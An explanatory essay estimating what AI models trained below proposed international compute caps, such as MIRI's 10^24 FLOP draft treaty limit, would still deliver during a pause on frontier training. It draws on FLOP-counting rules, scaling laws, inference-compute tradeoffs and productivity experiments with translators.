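# What AI training below a compute cap would still deliver during a pause on frontier training

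## What a compute cap permits, and how its benefit can be measured

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one AI model. Several groups of researchers have proposed such caps as the core of an international pause that would stop the largest training runs but allow smaller ones. Under the most detailed of these proposals, people would also keep the models finished before the pause.

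That proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would hold back AI that is "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" until people know how to build it safely, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the agreement gives up beneficial capabilities. A companion post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, says the aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk, and warns that a ceiling set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". MIRI does not estimate that value. Any estimate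 has to start from what developers could still build below the ceiling, and from what people would already have without it.

### Training compute and the other basic terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a computer compares the network's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

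Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition, in a training run. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Training usually achieves 20% to 60% of peak speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. At 40%, a thousand H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP. MIRI estimates that such a run costs around a million dollars.

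Developers train models in two stages. Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is any later training, whether on examples of good answers or through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that succeed. A domain fine-tune is a general model post-trained on data or tasks from one field, such as medicine. Pretraining has historically taken most of the compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that training on example answers added about 1% to the pretraining compute of Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta, while post-training accounted for roughly 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning. Even a small amount of post-training can substantially improve one skill. In one experiment they cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved its score on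 GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45% to 68% using extra compute equal to about 2% of its original training compute.

Researchers measure progress in pretraining by the loss. If a model gives the token that really comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the loss of the model is the average over a body of text it did not train on:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

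where T is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among seven or so equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs reached lower loss, and this regularity is the main reason for regulating compute at all. Loss is a poor guide to usefulness, however. MIRI calls the number meaningless in itself: somebody must first connect it to scores on a benchmark (a standard test) and then show that the benchmark resembles real work. Compute predicts the average over many tasks fairly well and the result on any single task badly.

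Two models with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of compute per token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, so its active parameters, those used for a given token, are a small part of the total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

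An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The European Commission (2025) sets a stricter test for "open-source" models under the EU's AI Act, also requiring a free licence and public information on the model's architecture and use. Access to the weights matters more for a pause than these extra requirements, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A scientific foundation model is trained on scientific data, such as protein sequences or weather records, and can be used for many tasks within its science.

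### The proposed caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four specify a compute cap: the MIRI draft; the plan for a "compute pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

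| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring from | Limit on post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence for changes that raise capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | none given |

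It is safer to treat the 10^25 in the second row as an order of magnitude than as an exact limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite for an initial ceiling, and they want an expert panel to revise it regularly. They say that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny", which is weaker than a ban. The taxonomy lists it as a prohibition, which is probably the intended meaning, since Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

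The 10^27 FLOP ceilings may also be lower in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten list a second limit in the plan by Miotti and colleagues, which caps processing speed at 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster at that speed would have to run at full speed without interruption for more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Large training runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, and four months at 10^19 FLOP/s yields about 10^26 FLOP. If the speed limit covers all the chips a run can use, the plan's practical ceiling is closer to 10^26 FLOP.

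MIRI set its cap a thousand times lower because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. It chose a number below the 2025 frontier, partly to leave a margin for methods to improve between the drafting of a treaty and its start. MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, whereas a developer can calculate training compute in advance and an outsider can check it. The draft treaty also restricts research on algorithms and allows exemptions for fields such as medicine. MIRI calls its figures guesses that negotiators should revisit.

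The benefit of training under the cap depends less on the exact ceiling than on one clause of the MIRI draft, which lets people go on using every model created before the agreement, including models far above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. They regard a ban on use as unworkable because the weights of many are already public, so they limit only further changes. Any new training of an old model counts as post-training and must stay below 10^23 FLOP. A sub-cap model, meaning one trained within the ceiling after the pause begins, would therefore arrive when stronger models are already in daily use.

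### What fits under each cap

A simple rule converts a ceiling into a model. For a network with N active parameters and D training tokens, training compute is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the network makes a prediction. Working backwards from the error to the adjustments takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, this comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give.

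Rearranging the equation to D = C / (6N) gives the largest amount of text a model of a given size can train on. The table shows this amount in trillions of tokens.

| Active parameters | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.56 | 56 | 556 | 5,560 |
| 8 billion | 0.21 | 21 | 208 | 2,080 |
| 32 billion | 0.05 | 5.2 | 52 | 521 |
| 70 billion | 0.02 | 2.4 | 24 | 238 |
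| 400 billion | 0.004 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 42 |

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its 2025 Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, a large corpus by the standards of published models. With that much text, a developer could train a model with up to 46 million active parameters under a cap of 10^22 FLOP, 4.6 billion at 10^24, 46 billion at 10^25 and 460 billion at 10^26. A 10^22 cap therefore permits only general language models that are very small or trained on little data. (The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models associates 10^23 FLOP with a one-billion-parameter model and a large dataset.) At 10^24, a developer can choose between a bigger model and more data. A 10^26 cap would barely constrain a 70-billion-parameter model, which would reach the cap only if trained on more than six times as much text as Qwen3.

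Developers' published parameter and token counts show that a cap at 10^24 would rule out training the mid-size models that people run on their own machines.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D | Against 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion (of 30.5 billion) | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^23 | below |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | below |
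| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | below |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | above |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | above |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10^24 | above |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to whether a model falls below the 10^24 FLOP line. Qwen3-8B is above the line because it was trained on so much text, while Microsoft's Phi-4, with nearly twice the parameters, is below it. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up as much memory as any other 30-billion-parameter model, but it has the lowest training compute in the table because only a tenth of its parameters are active. An 8-billion-parameter model crosses the line once its training text passes 21 trillion tokens. If developers keep adding data to their small models, more of each generation will be above the line.

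All six would be legal under a cap of 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 wouldn't remove any of them, since they already exist, but it would prevent anyone from training a new Gemma 3 27B on fresher data. Evidence about "small open models" therefore needs to be sorted by training compute before anyone applies it to a cap. The good record of a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP is little evidence of what developers could build under the MIRI draft's 10^24 cap, at least with the methods available when that model was trained. MIRI's own examples of near-frontier open models, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, exceed that cap by a factor of four or five.

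### What counts as training compute

The arithmetic above covers only pretraining. A working treaty would need rules for everything else, and the existing rules conflict, most seriously over distillation. An example is a student model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens, with Llama 3 405B as its teacher.

- The student's own training costs 6 × 8 billion × 2 trillion, or about 10^23 FLOP.
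- The teacher must also process the text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.7 × 10^24.
- Meta spent about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on training the teacher. Adding that gives 4 × 10^25.

The same student model can therefore be well under the MIRI ceiling, over it but under a cap of 10^25, or over both, depending on how its compute is counted. The highest count is about 400 times the lowest.

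Erben and colleagues favour the middle count. They count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state. If the teacher's parameters stay fixed, only the compute used to run it counts. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the AI Act also count the original model's compute towards a distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, but has no rule for counting a teacher's operations.

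Whether negotiators count a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total could matter more than a tenfold change in the cap. If they do, the strongest existing models can't be used as teachers under any cap below their own training compute. Otherwise, the training still allowed can draw on every model from before the pause.

Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, raises the same problem. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate it, arguing that a developer can reuse the text for other models and that an auditor can rarely tell which model wrote it. They concede that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model. The Commission's guidelines include this compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

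These disputes affect the models just below 10^24 FLOP in the table. Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on synthetic data from a stronger model. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B from larger models in its family, and Google used distillation throughout Gemma 3. If the teachers' training is counted, at least the Qwen model exceeds 10^24 FLOP, because training the largest model in its family, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 22 billion active parameters on the same corpus, took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

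Even a direct measurement of training compute is imprecise. An inspector can apply the 6ND rule or multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of training and the share of peak speed achieved. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the hardware method gave a figure for Phi-4 that much higher than the 6ND rule does, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the geometric mean of the two figures.

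Proposals also differ on whether to count failed experiments. Erben and colleagues would ignore them and count only the run that produced the final model, while the MIRI draft treats large searches over training settings as training when they update parameters. If a developer trained ten models to just under the ceiling and then joined them as the experts of one larger model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten. They admit that this could be a way of "hiding" FLOP, though they know of no evidence that anyone has used it to get round a threshold.

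### Three measures of benefit

There are at least three ways to measure how much a laboratory adds by training a good model under the cap. Advocates and critics of a pause can easily misunderstand each other if they use different ones.

Absolute ability is what the model can do, considered on its own. It can be measured by the model's score on a test, or by the time it saves a nurse or a programmer compared with working unaided. Most published evaluations report only absolute ability.

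Marginal benefit is what the model adds for people who already have the models from before the pause. Forgone benefit is what they would have gained from continued frontier training if there had been no pause. Both are differences between worlds. Let W0 be the value that people get from AI at some date if they have only the pre-pause models, W1 the value if they also have the sub-cap models, and W2 the value if training had continued without a cap. Then

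marginal benefit = W1 − W0
forgone benefit = W2 − W0

and the loss that remains, after sub-cap training has made up what it can, is W2 − W1. Value here has to include price, speed and privacy as well as the quality of answers.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose a medical model trained below the cap answers 85% of a set of diagnostic questions correctly, while unaided doctors answer 70%. Its absolute ability is high, but a hospital that can already use a pre-pause frontier model scoring 92% gains nothing from it, unless the new model is much cheaper to run. A clinic that may not send patient records outside its building must run any model that uses them on its own computers. If the best pre-pause model that fits on those computers scores 80%, the clinic gains five percentage points from the new one. The benefit should always be measured against the best older model a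 given user could actually have, which will sometimes be a small one.

A protein-sequence model that cannot write a sentence would show no ability on any general test. But if no pre-pause model does the same job, nearly everything a biologist gets from it is marginal benefit.

Forgone benefit can be small even where sub-cap training adds nothing. If the frontier model of the no-pause world would have scored 93% on those diagnostic questions, the hospital has lost only one point. In drug discovery or materials research, by contrast, a sub-cap model might be useful while the pause forgoes a far larger gain. Marginal and forgone benefit may also grow together over time, if sub-cap models improve every year but the models that nobody was allowed to train would have improved faster.

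The MIRI ceiling is meant to keep one of these measures low for general-purpose models. As a precaution, MIRI recommends "keeping AI capabilities below today's frontier". If the cap works as intended, a general model trained under it will be less capable than the best models already in use, so its marginal benefit has to come from a lower price, the option of running it privately, newer knowledge, or training data from a field that the older models never covered. The starting date also matters, because every strong model that developers finish before a pause raises W0, and with it the standard that each later sub-cap model has to beat.

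## What scaling laws predict for a model held below a cap

A developer working under a cap has a fixed amount of compute to divide between a bigger model and more training text. Scaling laws are equations that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers fit these equations to many small training runs that use the same methods, then extrapolate to larger runs. Scaling laws give the best available estimate of how much worse a 10^24 FLOP model would be than a larger model built the same way.

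### The loss formula and a worked example

The most widely used law comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and then a larger one, called Chinchilla, to test their result. The law has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, the third is the penalty for finite text, and the exponents α and β set how fast each penalty shrinks. Together the two penalties make up the reducible loss.

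In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a published plot and found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

Setting 6 × N × D equal to the cap and minimizing the law's predicted loss gives the compute-optimal model size, where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The table shows the results for the two lower caps and for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which represents a frontier run.

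| Training compute | Best model size | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 | 7.10 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 | 6.76 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 0.047 | 1.864 | 6.45 |

Five hundred times more compute lowers perplexity from 7.1 to about 6.5. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes roughly 50 times the compute.

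The figures are less certain than their decimal places imply. Hoffmann's runs went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, or roughly 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the first row is an extrapolation by a factor of 20 in compute and the last by a factor of 10,000. The gap in loss between those two rows is 0.10 with the corrected constants and would be 0.13 with the original ones. The constants were fitted to general text, so a protein or weather model would need its own fit.

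MIRI's more basic objection is that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, so we can't use them to forecast what the field as a whole will achieve while both are improving rapidly. The table therefore compares models trained with the same methods. It doesn't show how a 10^24 FLOP model trained several years into a pause would compare with a frontier model trained before the pause.

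### What a difference in loss is worth

The first and last rows differ in loss by 0.095, which means the larger model gives the actual next token about 10% more probability on (geometric) average. That could matter a lot or very little, depending on which tokens improve and how many of them a task needs.

A small fall in average loss can reflect a large gain in one skill. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, point out that a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the few tokens that depend on them. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a sum, and a model's probability for the right result rises from 10% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0022, less than a twentieth of the gap in loss between models trained with 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but it now usually adds correctly. Users might not notice a larger fall in loss if it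 came from slightly better predictions of punctuation and phrasing.

The length of the task matters too. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple approximation: if a model must get T tokens right in a row, and its reducible loss on each is L, it succeeds with probability e^(−LT). Using the reducible losses above gives these success rates:

| Tokens that must all be right | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
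|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| 10 | 24% | 39% | 62% |
| 30 | 1% | 6% | 24% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the approximation treats errors as independent and the average loss treats every token as equally hard, when most tokens in a real answer are easy and a few are decisive. They still show how the same difference in training can matter little for a one-word answer but determine whether a longer task is worth attempting.

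None of these formulas has a term for prices, hours of work saved or scientific discoveries, so estimating economic or scientific value takes other kinds of evidence, such as experiments with people at work.

### Whether limited models converge with the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues argue from diminishing returns that developers with small budgets will eventually have models nearly as good as anyone's. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leading developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from algorithms that make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. The gap in loss between them is

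gap = K × (C_meek)^(−γ) − K × (C_leader)^(−γ)

where C is effective compute, K is 1,070 and γ is 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero. The gap grows at first as the leader pulls away, then narrows because the leader has little reducible loss left to remove while the meek developer is still removing it. With these numbers it peaks a little over three years after the two start level. With the smaller exponent from an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

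A compute cap is more restrictive than a fixed budget because the same money buys more computation every year, while a cap of 10^24 FLOP does not change. Developers below the cap can therefore improve only through better methods. If methods did not improve, the gap in loss between their models and a frontier that kept growing would widen towards the whole reducible loss at the cap, which is 0.143 at 10^24 FLOP in the worked example. Even in this worst case, the forgone benefit, measured in loss, could not exceed that amount.

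Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on models imitating a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for models that learn through reinforcement learning or from their own synthetic data, which can acquire skills the text doesn't contain. They also make an exception for competitive settings, where a tiny advantage can decide who wins. Their data only partly support the argument. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, models in a fixed price range moved closer to the best models available. But when they used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

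Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, think that short tests make progress look slower than it is. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p and never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete a task of about 693 steps half the time. On a test of single steps, the second model would score 0.9 percentage points higher.

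They tested this with a task that needed almost no knowledge or planning. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first step. The larger models stayed accurate for considerably more steps, although even Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 steps. By the 6ND rule, Qwen3-4B took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is just below the MIRI ceiling, while Qwen3-32B took well above it.

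The experiment also showed that the formula is too simple, because models made more mistakes once their context contained their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but having them reason step by step before answering did. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out even four steps in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, carried out more than 100. Some of the handicap on long tasks therefore comes from how developers train and run a model rather than from its size.

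Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three *Meek Models* authors, have since narrowed the original claim. They prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between two developers eventually vanishes, provided that both keep gaining effective compute. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Even when a gap closes, it usually widens first and may take a long time to close.

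Their example is two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so as models improve, this engineer will see less and less difference between a cheap one and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep benefiting from larger models. Chess shows both patterns in a single skill. The best engines keep getting stronger, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

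A cap therefore loses little where people need a fixed job done well enough, such as sorting correspondence or answering routine medical questions. The loss is larger, and may keep growing, where each improvement lets a model do a longer or harder job, as in research. Greater reliability can matter a little or a lot. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute (the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply about 50), and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does.

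### What 809 released models show

Scaling laws come from controlled runs, whereas released models differ in their data, methods and developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these influences using the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For a model with score y and training compute C, they estimated

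ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer effect captures any lasting advantage of one company, its "secret sauce". The rest is specific to the individual model. They found b to be 0.79, which means that ten times more compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, and a score of 90% to about 95%. Among major developers, b was 1.10 for the smaller half of the models and 0.47 for the larger half. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that ten times more compute adds only one or two points at the top of the same test, though gains on any test must shrink as scores approach the maximum.

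Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They base this figure on the top-scoring models in the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's predicted score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, on the equation's log-odds scale. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers used an outside estimate that puts it at almost 5,000 times Llama 2 70B's. When they repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute was still the main source of frontier gains.

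Compute explains much less across the full sample of models, accounting for 32% of the variation in scores. The developer accounts for about 14%, and nearly half is specific to the individual model. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. These differences are larger than the tenfold step between a 10^24 and a 10^25 cap, so the cap a model was trained under only weakly predicts how good it will be.

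Efficiency improved most for small models. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correction for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period, or 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. But 15% is a low bar, and Mertens and colleagues list teacher models as a possible part of companies' "secret sauce". They count only a model's own parameters and tokens, so where a company used distillation, the reduction is overstated because the teacher's compute is left out. Some of the remaining reduction may come from preparing for particular tests, since the 41-fold spread within companies grew to 186-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems.

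The study also leaves out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. When the ten in the data are included, training compute accounts for less of the progress at the frontier, but it is still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become standard, so the 80–90% figure probably overstates the role of training compute in current systems.

### Training a small model for longer

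The compute-optimal model is often too expensive to use. At 10^24 FLOP it has 96 billion parameters, all of them active. Developers therefore often "over-train" a smaller model, using far more text than the optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model.

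The formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives the price of this choice for three dense models that each use the full 10^24 FLOP.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Running cost per token | Compute-optimal run with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.960 | 1 | 10^24 FLOP |
| 32 billion | 5.2 trillion | 1.971 | 1/3 | 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 8 billion | 21 trillion | 2.018 | 1/12 | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

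Reducing the model to 32 billion parameters lowers quality very little and cuts the running cost by two thirds. At 8 billion, the developer uses seven times as much training compute as a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss. Over-training therefore gives up some of the capability a capped run could reach in exchange for a model that a clinic or a small firm can afford to run on its own machines. Under a cap, no developer can make up that lost capability with a larger run.

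The real penalty for the smallest models is probably greater. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that quality kept improving in experiments with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that the usual fitting method overstates the benefit of extra data at such high ratios. There may also be a hard limit. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites research on a critical size below which a model can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much text it trains on, because common tasks take up all its capacity.

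A small model becomes more attractive if its users can try a problem several times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An 8-billion-parameter model can make about nine attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one, which would raise a 30% chance of success to 96%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds repeated attempts into the scaling law and fits it to 106 models. With the compute for answering held fixed, the best choice was a much smaller and more heavily over-trained model than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The researchers trained such models to check the prediction, and these did better than models that followed the Chinchilla rule, even after fine-tuning. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters,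 and the tasks were simple. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so the gain applies only when users can tell which attempt is right.

### Spending more compute on each answer

Repeated attempts and longer chains of reasoning both use inference compute, the computation a model performs when it answers a question. The compute caps apply to training, so a developer could try to make up for a smaller training run by using more inference compute on each question.

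*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) reviews several ways to replace training compute with inference compute. Its rule of thumb is that a single technique can cut training compute about tenfold while raising inference compute somewhat more than tenfold. Ruiloba Portilla, in a fellowship project at MIRI, found a similar rate in more recent models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with around 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though he reports 1.4. He compared the best models in each group rather than running a controlled experiment, so differences in method may explain some of the gap.

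The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and needs less compute per token. Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if developers scale parameters and data together, each use of a model trained with ten times the compute takes about three times as much compute. Generating fourteen times the tokens with a model a third the size therefore takes between four and five times the compute. That may be worthwhile for an occasional hard question but might not be for a service with millions of users, since each copy of the model uses more hardware and, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes, a provider can run fewer copies at once.

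Trading extra inference for training compute also stops working at some point. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says the trade works over a few orders of magnitude in many cases. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period, though newer models could use more tokens before this happened. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) compared extra inference with a model about 14 times larger at equal total compute. Extra inference tended to do better on easier questions and when the model had few queries to answer, but the larger model did better on the hardest questions or when there were many queries.

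OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, one on each side of the MIRI ceiling, which makes them a useful test. gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, so the smaller model used roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP if MIRI's estimate for the larger one is right. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark that Ruiloba Portilla examined. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, where a model handles simulated customer-service requests.

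Users of pre-pause frontier models can buy extra inference too. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens, so longer reasoning does not let a sub-cap model overtake a frontier model that is given as many tokens. Longer reasoning does reduce the benefit forgone during a pause. If the same exchange rate between training compute and tokens holds at the frontier, people could replace some of what a tenfold larger training run would have given them by running the best existing model for about 14 times as many tokens. This would help least on difficult scientific problems, where larger models make the best use of extra tokens and scores may level off before the existing model reaches an answer.

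## Experiments in which professionals worked with models of different training compute

The most direct way to measure how much a stronger model helps at work is to randomly assign workers models of different strengths, then time them and grade their work. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run two such experiments, both preregistered. They come closer than anything else to measuring how much productivity would be lost under a compute cap.

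### Translators with thirteen models

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators through two freelancing websites to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one paragraph unaided, as a measure of skill, and then five more with one of thirteen language models or, in the control group, with none. The 1,800 tasks covered economics abstracts, a parliamentary question about the harvest, a passage on sports sponsorship and a piece of literary prose. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of seven. Participants earned $10 for the whole set and $2 for every translation with an average grade of six or more, so they had reason to work both quickly and carefully.

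The table shows what a tenfold increase in training compute did. The intervals follow from the standard errors in Merali's regressions.

| Outcome | Change per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% shorter | 4.9% to 19.7% |
| Grade | 0.18 standard deviations higher | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | 16.1% higher | 4% to 29% |

Merali's revised version keeps these headline figures but adds a second, smaller estimate of the time saved. The 12.3% is a saving of 51 seconds divided by an average of 414 seconds, and a few very slow tasks can strongly affect an average in seconds. When he used the logarithm of time, which reduces the influence of such tasks, the saving was 8.9%, with an interval from 2.2% to 15.2%. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because five tasks by the same translator tend to resemble each other, and treating them as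 independent would overstate the precision.

The models spanned just over two orders of magnitude in training compute, and their average, inferred from the regression, was about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, between the two lower caps. The fitted line therefore gives a rough idea of how much a capped model helps. Translators took 601 seconds per text without AI, compared with an estimated 454 seconds with a 10^24 FLOP model, 403 with a 10^25 model and 352 with a 10^26 model. By these estimates, the 10^24 model saves 74% as much time as the 10^25 model and 59% as much as the 10^26 model. However, the unaided time is based on only 108 tasks and could be off by a minute and a half either way. Estimated quality with a 10^24 model is the same as without AI, 4.51 out of seven, so the model's only benefit is speed.

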